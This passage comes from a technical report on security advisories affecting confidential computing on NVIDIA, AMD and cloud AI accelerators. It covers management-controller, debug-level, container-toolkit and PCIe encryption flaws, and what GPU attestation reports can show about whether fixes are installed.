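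The administrator of a BMC is usually an employee of the operator, or an intruder who has stolen an employee's account. Confidential mode is meant to keep out both. NVIDIA scored the flaw at 8.1, but it would have scored 9.2 if the attack didn't require high privileges.

The operator gains less from controlling the HMC than the score suggests, because a BMC administrator can already switch off the server and update its firmware. An intruder gains more, because running code on the HMC might let them stay on the server after the operator has cleaned up the BMC, or feed false version numbers to the operator's inventory system.

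Nothing published shows that someone who controls the HMC can read prompts or model weights. The GPU keeps its keys in slots that the hypervisor can't access, runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and is supposed to close every management path to tenant data. The HMC's administrator can still disrupt the GPUs and might be able to install an older VBIOS. The verdict for a confidential VM is therefore "affects availability only", if the customer rejects old firmware. This verdict depends on NVIDIA's account of the management paths, which no outside researcher appears to have tested.

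The CVSS vector is inconclusive. It rates the impact on integrity and availability as high and the impact on confidentiality as low, meaning that an attacker gets some restricted information but can't choose what. NVIDIA didn't calculate these values for confidential mode.

NVIDIA's HGX firmware 1.6.0 fixes the flaw, but a customer can't easily confirm that a machine has the fix because the attestation report covers the GPU's firmware but not the HMC's. A VBIOS from a later HGX package suggests that the operator installed the whole package, though the operator might have updated the parts separately.

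A nearly identical flaw, CVE-2025-23337, appeared in newer hardware six months later. It lets a BMC administrator become administrator of the HMC on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. The September 2025 bulletin for DGX and HGX controllers, which Vulners dates to 16 September, covers only this flaw. An extracted copy of the bulletin, *CVE-2025-23337*, lists version 1.3 as the fix for GB200 and 0.8 for GB300. It lists version 0.6 for B300 as both affected and fixed, so B300 owners would need to ask NVIDIA which version fixes the flaw.

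The same copy lists a score of 8.7, which doesn't match its own vector. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), a record from Croatia's national response team, lists the correct score of 6.7. That is lower than the Hopper flaw's 8.1, even though the impact on confidentiality is now high, because the scope differs. NVIDIA assumed in 2025 that the damage would stay within the HMC, so "high" refers to the controller's own secrets and doesn't imply that the attacker could read GPU memory.

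### The debug-level flaws of September 2025

The flaws that could let an attacker set an unsafe debug level are in a different bulletin from the controller flaws, though the two bulletins are easy to confuse. NVIDIA published the CVE records for these debug-level flaws on 4 September 2025. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a VBIOS misconfiguration, and GCVE (2025) describes the same problem, CVE-2025-23302, in the LS10, the chip NVIDIA uses as its NVSwitch.

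Chips have debug features that let the engineers developing them stop a processor or read its internal state. The debug access level determines which features are available and to whom. A chip in a customer's data centre should run at a level that blocks access to anything sensitive. An unsafe level would restore some of that access.

NVIDIA scored both flaws at only 4.2, although they sound alarming for a GPU that holds encryption keys. The attacker needs an ordinary local account, and the attack is difficult. NVIDIA rates the impact on confidentiality as "none" and lists denial of service as the only result. This may be because the exposed debug level lets someone interfere with the chip but not read its memory.

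The published verdict is therefore "affects availability only", but it deserves less trust than usual because the vector includes a low impact on integrity. An attacker could change something, and NVIDIA doesn't specify what. A customer with valuable weights should insist on fixed firmware. Checking the debug status in the attestation results is also sensible, but NVIDIA hasn't said whether an attack through these flaws would change it.

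The flaws affect Hopper firmware up to and including version 1.7.1 and Blackwell firmware up to and including 1.2.0. NVIDIA required firmware 1.7.0 or later when it announced Protected PCIe, and its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* recommends 1.7.0 because of the known fault in 1.6.0. A machine using Protected PCIe can therefore follow this guidance and still have the debug flaws.

According to the matrix, NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading machines from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the board itself rejects the older firmware, an attacker who controls the HMC can't install it. If NVIDIA merely advises against the downgrade, the customer still has to check the firmware version.

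### Switches in Protected PCIe

A flaw in an NVSwitch matters most in Protected PCIe, because all the traffic between the eight GPUs passes through the switches unencrypted. When a model is spread across several GPUs, this traffic includes intermediate results calculated from users' prompts and may include some of the weights. If debug access to a switch let the operator copy that traffic, CVE-2025-23302 would break isolation from outside. NVIDIA's score of 4.2 implies that it doesn't, but the flaw deserves a higher priority than that score suggests for anyone using this mode.

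Under the passthrough arrangement in NVIDIA's release notes, the customer's VM runs the switch driver, so the host has limited access to the switches while the customer is using them. The operator still installs the switch firmware, however, so the customer needs to attest the switches too. The procedure in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* checks the following:

- Every GPU is in Protected PCIe mode.
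- Every switch has the proper configuration.
- The connections between the devices match the expected layout.
- The measurements of all the devices are valid.

These checks should catch modified switch firmware or a GPU the operator left in the wrong mode. As with GPU firmware, they don't reveal an attacker who exploits a flaw in genuine switch firmware once the firmware is running.

Physical taps on NVLink remain a risk in this mode. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* called the mode an explicit trade-off between performance and security, but listed practical obstacles for an attacker. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode its signals is probably hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might slow the link or corrupt data, which the customer could notice.

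These obstacles would stop a curious technician, but they are a weaker defence against a government or a wealthy competitor that controls the building. A customer worried about such attackers is better off using single-GPU mode if the model fits on one GPU. This mode avoids the switches entirely, and Alibaba Cloud notes that a firewall on the GPU then stops other GPUs from reaching its memory over NVLink. If the model needs several GPUs, the customer can use Blackwell GPUs, which encrypt the traffic between them, so an attacker who compromises a switch should see only encrypted data.

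### How an outsider can gain the operator's powers

An outsider who breaks into the operator's management tools can try any remaining flaw that only the operator could otherwise reach.

The DGX H100 had serious BMC flaws in its first year. Cybersecurity Help lists 15 from the August 2023 bulletin. The worst, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25528* (2023), scored 9.8. An attacker without an account could run code on the BMC by sending a malformed packet to its web server. Version 23.08.18 fixed the flaw. Another flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25529* (2023), also affected the older DGX A100. An attacker could work out another user's session token, which keeps that user logged in, from small differences in the server's response times.

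On a server that also had CVE-2024-0114, an attacker who gained administrator access to the BMC could have gone on to access the HMC. Both steps require a connection to the management network, so operators should keep it separate from the internet and from tenants.

NVIDIA later tightened the defaults of the management controller (BMC). Version 23.09.20 disabled an old login method after a factory reset. Version 24.01.05 let operators restrict or hide IPMI, the interface the host's operating system uses to send commands to the BMC. Restricting IPMI helps when an attacker has taken over the host and tries to reach the BMC from there.

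Fleet software carries a greater risk because a single program may control thousands of servers. The table shows some of the flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in such software in 2026:

| Flaw | Software | What the attacker needs | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65113 | Infrastructure Controller, which sets up and manages bare-metal servers | Probably only a network connection, judging by the score of 9.8 | Control of the program |
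| CVE-2026-24169 | Unified Fabric Manager, which manages networks between servers | An ordinary account and access to a neighbouring network | Running code, gaining privileges, reading data |
| CVE-2026-24184 | Cumulus Linux, an operating system for network switches | The ability to send the switch a malformed message | Running code on the switch |
| CVE-2026-47483 | DCGM Exporter, which publishes GPU health data | A network connection and no account | Crashing the monitoring |

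CVE-2026-65113 involves hard-coded credentials, a password or key that the developers built into the program. It is typically the same in every copy, so an attacker who extracts it from one can use it against other companies. According to Security NEXT, the same bulletin includes a missing login check on an important function and a flaw that lets attackers inject database commands. The flaws affect all versions up to 1.9, and version 2.0 fixes them. An operator who finds signs of a break-in should also replace any BMC passwords that the program stored.

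The flaws in Infrastructure Controller don't by themselves break a confidential VM's isolation, because the program runs outside the VM. An attacker who exploited them could shut down servers or perhaps install old firmware across a fleet. Tenants of ordinary bare-metal servers face more risk, since anyone who can replace the operating system can read whatever the server processes afterwards. Customers of Confidential Bare Metal should ask who runs the software that sets up their servers and how they would detect an altered operating system.

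The network flaws matter when a workload uses more than one server. Confidential mode doesn't encrypt the network traffic between servers, so software in the VM has to do it. An attacker who controls a switch can then delay or drop the data but can't read it. stack.watch's *Low-Priv Auth Code Injection in NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Plugin API* (2026) describes a flaw in Unified Fabric Manager that let a user with few privileges inject code through a request to add or manage plugins.

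An attacker can exploit the flaw in Cumulus Linux without logging in. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that the attack uses a malformed message in LLDP, a protocol that network devices use to announce themselves to their neighbours. The same bulletin covers a flaw in the remote-login settings of NVOS. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists the NVOS version for GB300 among the affected products, so operators of these systems have switch software to update as well as GPU firmware.

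The DCGM Exporter flaw affects only availability, but it could help hide another attack. NVIDIA's advice on Rowhammer tells operators to watch for memory errors, and an operator whose monitoring has crashed may miss them. Markovic (2026) reported in *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* that hundreds of GPU servers were exposed to the flaw.

### Is the Container Toolkit inside the confidential VM?

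A container packages an application with the files it needs, but normally shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit needs high privileges on that machine to give containers access to GPUs, so a flaw in it can let a malicious container escape and take over the machine.

In 2025, the security company Wiz found such a flaw, CVE-2025-23266. Wiz had earlier used similar escapes to reach customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists Toolkit 1.17.8 as the fixed version. For the GPU Operator, which installs NVIDIA's software across a cluster, AhnLab lists version 25.3.1 as fixed but Wiz lists it as vulnerable, so a later version is safer.

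The Toolkit had another serious flaw in July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes a race condition, with a severity score of 8.5, that could let an attacker run code, gain privileges or tamper with data. The flaw affects Toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* confirms that Toolkit 1.19.1 fixes it.

Whether these flaws threaten a confidential workload depends on how the customer runs its containers:

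- **Ordinary containers on the host.** The Toolkit is outside any confidential VM. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* lists it among the software for machines that run traditional containers. An escape gives the attacker control of the host, which confidential mode is built to withstand.
- **Containers in a VM that the customer built.** A customer who installs the Toolkit in its own confidential VM brings the flaw inside. A malicious container could then take over the VM and read all the data there. The verdict is "weakens isolation from inside".
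- **NVIDIA's confidential containers.** Each group of containers gets its own VM. According to NVIDIA's *Early Access*, a program called NVRC prepares the GPU inside that VM, which is the job that the Toolkit does on an ordinary machine.

Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes a VM image for confidential containers that contains NVRC, the GPU driver, an attestation agent and unspecified "NVIDIA user space tools", which could include parts of the Toolkit. Even if they do, an escape would reach only the VM that the malicious container already runs in, though it could expose the secrets of any other container in that VM.

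Confidential containers also seldom share a server with ordinary GPU containers, because NVIDIA's release notes require the operator to set every GPU on a host to confidential mode. An attacker who escapes from an ordinary GPU container would therefore usually be on a different server and need another way to reach the confidential container.

The first general release of NVIDIA's confidential containers specifies GPU Operator 26.3.1, which CVE-2026-24260 affects. The notes for the next release, 1.1.0, list newer versions of Kata Containers and of containerd, the program that starts the containers, but not of GPU Operator. Security scanners may therefore flag a cluster that follows NVIDIA's tested configuration exactly. Administrators should first update any machines in the cluster that run ordinary containers, where an attacker could use the flaw to take over the host.

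## Disclosures for AMD, Intel and cloud providers' own accelerators

AMD and Intel sell data-centre GPUs, and Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) design AI chips for their own clouds. A flaw in one of these products matters for confidential computing only if the chip has a mode that blocks the operator from accessing its memory. Without such a mode, the operator can already read that memory, so a driver flaw gives the operator little additional access.

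### Which other accelerators have a confidential mode

In its white paper on the CDNA 5 architecture, AMD says that its newest data-centre GPU, the Instinct MI455X, supports a trusted execution environment with Trusted I/O, and that a guest VM does not need to trust the host's operating system. If the VM uses several GPUs, the protection extends to all of them. The links between GPUs can encrypt traffic with AES-256-GCM, but this is optional, so a customer would have to check that it is on. The white paper covers all of this in a few sentences and does not explain how the GPU keeps the host out of its memory.

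AMD's Trusted I/O lets a confidential VM work with a device directly. According to AMD's paper on the technology, the VM first retrieves the device's identity and configuration and decides whether to trust it. If it does, the device can use the VM's private memory, so the two no longer need a bounce buffer. The underlying standard, TDISP, requires the device to isolate the guest's data from the host's software.

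Few customers are likely to have used the MI455X yet, because AMD expected volume deployments only in the second half of 2026. The MI455X is designed for Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs. The related MI430X is due in 2027.

AMD (2026) advertises confidential computing for the MI350P, an older card that fits ordinary servers, but attributes it to the card combined with EPYC 9005 processors and their SEV memory encryption. The card itself provides secure boot, attestation and encrypted GPU communication. Secure boot and attestation help show that a GPU is genuine and runs trusted firmware, but not that the host cannot read its memory. AMD lists similar features for the rest of the MI350 series. Customers should treat these GPUs as having no confidential mode unless AMD documents Trusted I/O for them.

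Intel's clearest role in confidential GPU computing is supplying processors whose TDX feature protects VMs that use NVIDIA GPUs. Customers considering Intel's own data-centre GPUs should look for a document that names the chip, the confidential-computing mode and the signed report that proves the mode is on. If Intel can't supply one, advisories about its GPU driver get the verdict "does not apply", and customers should assume that the operator can read the workload.

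### AMD's graphics bulletins

AMD covers workstation cards, laptop graphics and data-centre accelerators in the same bulletins, which makes much of each bulletin irrelevant to a cloud customer. The bulletins of August 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 together describe 54 flaws. Only 28 of those affect Instinct accelerators from the MI210 onwards, and none of the three lists the MI455X.

AMD often releases a fix long before it discloses the flaw:

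| Flaw | What goes wrong | Fix released | Flaw disclosed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36312 | A guest VM can read and write the memory of the host and other guests, through the GPU's JPEG hardware. | December 2024 | August 2025 | 8 months |
| CVE-2024-36319 | Debug code left active in the video firmware lets an attacker read and write hardware registers. | November 2024 | February 2026 | 15 months |
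| CVE-2024-36323 | A guest VM can reach JPEG registers that belong to another VM, and possibly that VM's data. | December 2024 | May 2026 | 17 months |
| CVE-2026-0427 | The GPU firmware does not properly clear registers that several VMs share. | June 2025 | May 2026 | 11 months |

The delay between releasing a fix and publishing the bulletin favours operators who install every release, since they have the fix before attackers read about the flaw. An operator who updates only in response to bulletins could have run the MI300X for more than a year with a serious flaw in the isolation between tenants.

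AMD (2025) gave CVE-2024-36312 a severity score of 8.8. A tenant who exploited it would gain roughly the host's powers. A confidential VM on the same server should withstand an attacker with those powers, but an ordinary VM would not.

AMD's severity scores are hard to compare with NVIDIA's. AMD (2026) scores CVE-2024-36319 at 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 but 6.3 under CVSS 4.0. By May, AMD was publishing only CVSS 4.0 scores, while NVIDIA's records from that month use CVSS 3.1.

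AMD's tables also contain gaps and errors. The May bulletin describes CVE-2025-0040, which lets someone with physical access read or overwrite registers through a debug port, but lists no affected products. It also dates one ROCm 6.3 fix to January 2024, 11 months before the release date it gives for other fixes in the same version.

### CVE-2026-0427, a firmware flaw between tenants

CVE-2026-0427 affects AMD accelerators including the MI210, MI300X and MI325X. AMD (2026) says an administrator of one guest VM could use it to access register resources shared with another VM.

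The vulnerable code runs on the GPU and matters when several VMs share that GPU, either at once or perhaps one after another. The attacker is another tenant, outside the victim's VM, and the possible results include loss of confidentiality and integrity. On a GPU in confidential mode, the verdict would be "breaks isolation from outside". The affected GPUs have no documented confidential mode, so the verdict is "does not apply".

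Flaws of this kind could matter more on the MI455X. According to AMD's white paper, the chip can be split into up to eight partitions, which isolate VMs from one another. NVIDIA rules out sharing a GPU in confidential mode, but AMD's paper doesn't specify whether a partition can be confidential. If it can, a tenant's protection will depend on the firmware that separates the partitions.

AMD scored the flaw at only 4.6, partly because the attacker needs administrator rights, which cloud tenants usually have in their own VMs.

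The fix is in version 8.2.0.K of GIM, the driver that shares an AMD GPU among VMs. GIM runs on the host, so the victim can't install the fix or check which version is running.

AMD cannot fix CVE-2024-21950, another flaw in the May bulletin, because it locks the affected code at the factory. The flaw is an out-of-bounds read in the remote management firmware of the MI300A, MI300X, MI308X and MI325X. AMD scores it at 1.8 and says that this firmware holds no GPU data that could leak.

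### CVE-2026-43603, a crash in the Linux driver

AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference* describes a flaw that two researchers at the security company SecMate reported. When a program asks the driver to clear graphics memory under certain conditions, the driver can try to use a null pointer and crash the kernel.

When a VM has the whole GPU, the driver runs in the VM's kernel. Any program that can send the request can trigger the flaw, and nothing in the description suggests that the host can. AMD lists a crash as the only result. On a confidential GPU, the flaw would be rated "affects availability only", but it could be more serious, because Quarkslab turned a similar crash in NVIDIA's driver into full control of the kernel.

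The notice covers Instinct models from the MI210 to the MI355X. It omits the MI455X, which means AMD believes that chip is unaffected, according to the company's general note on such lists. The strict verdict for the listed GPUs is again "does not apply".

AMD published the notice on 8 September 2026 and lists driver 31.40, dated 15 July, as the fix. The notice's introduction still describes the update as planned, and the dates in its table are labelled as targets. Administrators should therefore check that the installed driver is 31.40 or later instead of relying on the date.

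### The flaws in PCIe link encryption

In December 2025, researchers disclosed three flaws in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), a standard that several vendors share. IDE encrypts traffic on the link between a processor and a device such as a GPU. Trusted I/O and similar designs need this protection because they remove the bounce buffer.

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes the flaws as mistakes in the specification itself, so a vendor could follow the standard correctly and still have them:

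- **CVE-2025-9612.** The receiver lacks a check on the order of packets, so an attacker could rearrange them and make it process old data.
- **CVE-2025-9613.** After a request times out, a new request can reuse its tag. An attacker who injects a packet with the matching tag could make the receiver accept the wrong data.
- **CVE-2025-9614.** When a device changes hands, the link may not fully clear the old session or replace its keys. Writes left over from the previous VM could then take effect in the next one.

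An attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe link, which the operator has. CERT describes the damage as loss of integrity, but AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) also mentions loss of confidentiality for the second and third flaws. The flaws are therefore classified as "breaks isolation from outside" for a VM that relies on IDE with an affected processor, although the attacker must produce quite specific traffic patterns.

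AMD nevertheless scored each flaw at 1.8. Its vectors assume a difficult attack by someone with high privileges, which the operator already has.

SecurityWeek reported that Intel employees found the flaws. CERT contacted 25 organisations, which answered as follows by 9 December 2025:

| Answer | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Affected | AMD, Intel |
| Not affected | NVIDIA, Dell, F5 Networks, Keysight |
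| Unknown | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, CoreWeave, Oracle, Meta and 12 others |

AMD believes its EPYC 9005 processors and their embedded versions may be affected. It named no fixed version in its December notice and promised an update once it had more details from PCI-SIG, the industry group behind the PCIe standard. Intel referred CERT to its own advisory, INTEL-SA-01409. SC Media's *New PCIe flaws hit Intel, AMD processors* lists certain Xeon 6 processors and the Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B series among Intel's affected products.

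NVIDIA gave no reason for its answer. The answer probably makes little difference to its current customers, because Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used the bounce buffer as of driver 590, and the buffer's encryption should already detect replayed or reordered data.

That could change once Blackwell GPUs start to use link encryption. NVIDIA can vouch only for its own end of the link. An unpatched EPYC 9005 or Xeon 6 processor at the other end might still accept reordered data from an unaffected GPU. Customers should check the processor's status before they switch.

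The flaws matter less for AMD's own GPUs than they might seem to. The MI350P is a PCIe card that AMD pairs with the affected EPYC 9005, but it has no documented Trusted I/O support, so there may be no encrypted link to attack. The MI455X connects to its processor over AMD's Infinity Fabric instead of PCIe. It can still use PCIe for its network cards, so a customer who wants those cards inside the protected boundary has reason to ask AMD whether the fixes are in place.

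PCI-SIG has drafted a change to the standard, and CERT expects vendors to release fixes through firmware and hardware updates. Until AMD says which version contains the fixes, EPYC 9005 customers cannot set a minimum version to guard against these flaws.

### What customers of Google and AWS can see

Most customers rent Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium as a service. The provider designs the chip, runs the server and installs the firmware, so it can fix a flaw across its fleet without telling anyone. This secrecy helps by keeping attackers from learning about the flaw from the fix. But customers can't tell whether the machines they used had the flaw, or for how long, so they wouldn't know to replace keys that an attacker might have copied.

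CERT notified Google and Amazon of the PCIe flaws on 14 October 2025. When it published eight weeks later, it still had no status from either company, so it listed both as "Unknown". Either may have been unaffected, or may have fixed its servers without announcing it.

Google and AWS both give customers some protection. Google runs its own Gemini models on TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service that it says prevents its staff from accessing users' data. But this does not help a company that wants to keep its own model secret on a rented TPU. AWS says that Nitro, the system its current servers are built on, gives its employees no way to log in to a customer's machine. But Nitro's design does not by itself let a customer find out which firmware a Trainium chip is running.

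A customer with valuable model weights should ask both providers whether the accelerator itself produces a signed report, whether the report identifies the accelerator's firmware, and whether the provider will disclose flaws after fixing them. Without satisfactory answers, the customer is trusting the provider rather than the hardware.

### Who can check and install a fix

| Vendor | Do its notices name firmware versions? | Can a customer attest the version? | Who installs the fix? |
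|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Usually as a driver or HGX package version | Yes for GPU firmware, no for the HMC | Customer for the driver and its firmware, provider for the rest |
| AMD | Usually as a software or firmware bundle | AMD advertises attestation, but its bulletins do not link fixes to measurements | Customer or provider, depending on the flaw |
| Intel (processors) | SC Media's report on the PCIe flaws names processor lines, not firmware versions | TDX reports cover the processor's security version, not a GPU | Provider |
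| Google and AWS | Neither had given CERT a status on the PCIe flaws | Customers have to ask | Provider for chip firmware |

AMD spreads its fixes across several kinds of bundle, which is the main obstacle to checking whether its GPUs are patched. A fix might be in ROCm (AMD's software platform for GPU computing), GIM, a firmware package such as MU4, or a tested combination that AMD calls a BKC. Fixing CVE-2021-46745 in the MI210 and MI250 requires both ROCm 6.4 and MU4. To use attestation, a customer would need to know which firmware measurements belong to each bundle.

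AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a flaw that can leave one program's data on the GPU for another to read. On the MI210, protecting VMs from one another requires a new host driver and the MU4 firmware, which the provider installs. Protecting programs within one VM requires ROCm 6.3.1, which the customer can install. AMD's remedy is a new operating mode that someone has to enable, and it slows GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once. A provider could therefore install every update and still leave the protection off.

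## What an attestation report shows about a fix

A customer can check an NVIDIA GPU for some fixes without trusting the operator. The GPU signs an attestation report that contains measurements, mostly hashes. A hash is a short value calculated from a piece of firmware or a setting, and it changes if the original changes. NVIDIA publishes the expected values for each version.

NVIDIA presents attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. This does not prove that the firmware has the latest fixes, and the report leaves out several components that may need them.

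### How GPU attestation works

A program called a verifier makes the checks. It can run in the confidential VM, or the VM can send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. Gu and colleagues traced the steps on an H100:

1. **Nonce.** The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU has to include this number in the report it signs, so the operator can't replay a report from before a downgrade.
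2. **Certificate chain.** The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies one for its permanent identity key and one for the key that signs reports. The kernel driver supplies the other three, which link the GPU to NVIDIA. The verifier replaces the topmost certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise vouch for a fake GPU. It also asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has lost its validity.
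3. **Signed measurements.** The verifier obtains the attestation report and checks its signature. The report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.
4. **Manifests.** The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference manifest for that driver version and another for that VBIOS version. It checks the signature on both.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with the values that the manifests allow. A single mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail.
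6. **Claims.** The verifier gives its results as claims, which are named fields such as a version number or the outcome of one check.

A verifier that runs locally still depends on NVIDIA for its manifests and certificate status, according to Intel's (2026) guide to its own attestation service.

NVIDIA generates the manifests as part of each driver and VBIOS build. They cover the GPU's hardware configuration, its VBIOS, its state during and after start-up, and the firmware the driver loads onto it. The manifests are hard to interpret. The example in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* labels its entries "Measurement_0", "Measurement_1" and so on. A customer who compares the manifests for two versions can see which hashes changed, but not which of them belongs to the GSP firmware.

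The NVIDIA engineer who described the GPU's start-up chain also wrote, in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, that one partition of the GSP handles the attestation messages and another signs them. If that is right, a flaw in the signing partition could let an attacker forge reports.

After a successful check, the customer's software can switch the GPU to its ready state. Gu and colleagues describe this switch as the user's choice, so a GPU in the ready state is not proof that anyone compared its versions with a bulletin. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its operations guide that switching the ready state off again stops the driver from loading until someone resets the whole VM.

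### Reading a set of claims

The example below uses field names from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* with an invented set of values for a Hopper GPU:

```
"x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version": "580.95.05"
"x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version":  "96.00.CF.00.02"
"measres":                     "success"
"dbgstat":                     "disabled"
"secboot":                     true
```

- **Driver version.** Version 580.95.05 contains the fixes from October 2025 but not those from May 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24198*, for example, lists every R580 driver for Linux before 580.159.03 as affected.
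- **VBIOS version.** NVIDIA's bulletins give the version of the whole HGX firmware package, so this number needs translating. Lenovo Press lists 96.00.CF.00.02 together with HGX firmware 1.7.0 in a tested configuration for one of its servers, the ThinkSystem SR680a V3. If the same pairing applies here, the GPU still has the debug-level flaw CVE-2025-23301, which affects Hopper packages up to 1.7.1.
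- **Measurement result.** "Success" means that the measurements match the manifests for the two versions above.
- **Debug status.** The GPU's debug facilities are off. This is the right setting, but it doesn't show that NVIDIA's fix for the debug-level flaw is installed.
- **Secure boot.** The GPU checks signatures when it starts. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, this allows only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which includes NVIDIA's old firmware.

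The last three lines are all good news, but this GPU probably has known flaws in both kinds of firmware. The only way to tell from this report is to look up the versions in the first two lines. The letters in VBIOS versions are hexadecimal digits, so 96.00.D9 comes after 96.00.CF, and both come after 96.00.9F. A script that expects decimal numbers may compare them incorrectly.

A real set of claims is longer. Version 3.0 of the format, which NVIDIA's service adopted in April 2025, defines 31 claims for each GPU. Many cover single steps, such as whether the verifier could download a manifest or whether the nonce matched, and none lists known vulnerabilities.

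Version numbers are little evidence of a fix unless the other checks pass. In an example from Intel, two Blackwell GPUs have identical driver and VBIOS versions in their claims. The first passes, but the second has the measurement result "comparison-fail", and its manifests do not match its versions. Someone who looked only at the version numbers would accept both. No version check addresses forged or relayed attestation, which is a separate weakness.

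### The modified kernel driver that passed

Attestation can pass with a modified kernel driver, even though the phrase "driver version" in the claims suggests that attestation covers it. A developer studying Hopper's confidential mode expected the driver manifest to contain hashes of NVIDIA's kernel modules, but attestation still passed after the developer compiled and loaded a modified module for another experiment.

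The developer asked about this on NVIDIA's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* According to the reply, the GPU measures what runs on it: its VBIOS, its fuses (tiny one-time switches that store settings permanently) and the firmware that the kernel driver loads onto it. The "driver" measurements cover that firmware. The reply said that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly."

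This is only one developer's experience, but it is unsurprising given the design. The kernel driver runs on the server's main processor, in memory that the GPU cannot independently inspect. The driver also delivers the attestation report to the verifier.

The driver version in the claims is still useful as a sanity check for customers who built the VM image themselves, because the kernel module and the firmware come in one package and normally have the same version. It proves nothing about an image that someone else built, because that person could have altered the module without changing the firmware. The GPU's claims also don't change when a customer fixes a flaw by patching NVIDIA's open-source kernel module.

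Proof has to come from the confidential VM's own attestation, which the server's processor signs. *EnclaveX* describes the general procedure: the customer receives a signed report of boot measurements and compares them with the expected values. The developer in the forum thread concluded that the kernel driver needs this kind of check, and suggested two Linux features for it:

- **dm-verity** checks each block of a disk against a tree of hashes as Linux reads it. If the VM's boot measurement includes the hash at the top of the tree, any change to the kernel module on that disk changes the measurement.
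- **IMA** calculates hashes of files as Linux opens or loads them. It can record these hashes for a verifier or refuse files that lack a valid signature.

Without such a feature, the VM's measurement may not include the driver. Linux usually loads the NVIDIA module from disk after the kernel has started, so a measurement that covers only the virtual firmware and the kernel would be the same for a fixed module and a vulnerable one. Intel's TDX has one measurement of the VM's initial contents and four registers that software can add to later. In Intel's sample token, the last register is all zeros, so the software in that VM apparently added nothing to it.

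Even a measurement that covers the driver is a hash that doesn't contain the version number. Whoever builds the image has to calculate the expected hash and record which driver version it represents. This is easy for a customer that builds its own image, but harder for a model owner that sends weights to a VM built by a service provider. To check the driver version, the model owner needs either the image or instructions that reproduce it exactly. Otherwise, it has to trust the provider's claim.

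### The evidence for each kind of fix

| Fix | What changes in the evidence | Who can usually check it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | No GPU measurement. The confidential VM's measurement changes if it covers the module. | Customer |
| Driver-loaded firmware | `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version`, and measurements in the driver manifest | Customer |
| VBIOS | `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version`, and measurements in the VBIOS manifest | Customer |
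| NVSwitch firmware | `x-nvidia-switch-bios-version`, and measurements in the switch's own report | Customer who attests the switches |
| HMC firmware | Nothing in the GPU or switch claims | Operator |
| BMC firmware | Nothing in the GPU or switch claims. Some newer NVIDIA hardware signs a separate report. | Operator |

An ordinary driver update should change the evidence in both of the first two rows. If the GPU's driver version changes but the VM's measurement doesn't, the measurement probably doesn't cover the driver files.

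The switches need a separate check because a GPU's claims don't include the switch firmware version. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists a separate measurement result, debug status and secure-boot status for each switch. For the debug-level flaw in the LS10 switch, the customer would compare the switch's BIOS version with the version in the fixed HGX package.

The last two rows explain why a customer who attests every GPU and switch on an HGX server still has no direct evidence that the operator fixed CVE-2024-0114, the HMC flaw.

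NVIDIA has documented more useful measurements for one newer product, the switch tray of its GB200 racks. A separate root-of-trust chip protects the BMC's firmware and signs measurements of it, which NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists. In the current numbering, measurement 62 is a hash of the firmware that the BMC started from. Measurement 18 is a security version number, which the GPU's claims don't include. Vendors typically raise this number when older versions become unsafe.

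NVIDIA publishes reference values for the tray's BMC, NVSwitches and FPGA (a programmable chip), and for the start-up firmware of its main processor. The list doesn't include an HMC. The same approach could work for one, but a customer shouldn't assume that an HGX board offers it.

Tenants seldom have the access needed to read these measurements. The BMC collects them and provides them over the management network, and NVIDIA requires a login. An operator could run the check for a tenant, though. The tenant would supply a nonce, and the operator would return the signed result, which it couldn't alter without invalidating the signature. The tenant would still need other assurance that the result came from the right machine.

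A check made soon after an update on these trays may also show a mismatch although nothing is wrong. Each component keeps two copies of its firmware, and the root-of-trust chip reports on both. The update replaces one copy first, and copying the new firmware to the second slot can take a few minutes.

### Why an old version can pass

The comparison with the manifests doesn't test whether a version is recent. The verifier reads the version numbers from the attestation report and then downloads the manifests for those versions, so if a GPU runs firmware from 2023, the verifier compares it with reference values from 2023. As *EnclaveX* (2026) accurately puts it, after a full match the GPU "is assumed to be in an expected state", which here means that the firmware is as NVIDIA built it, including any flaws.

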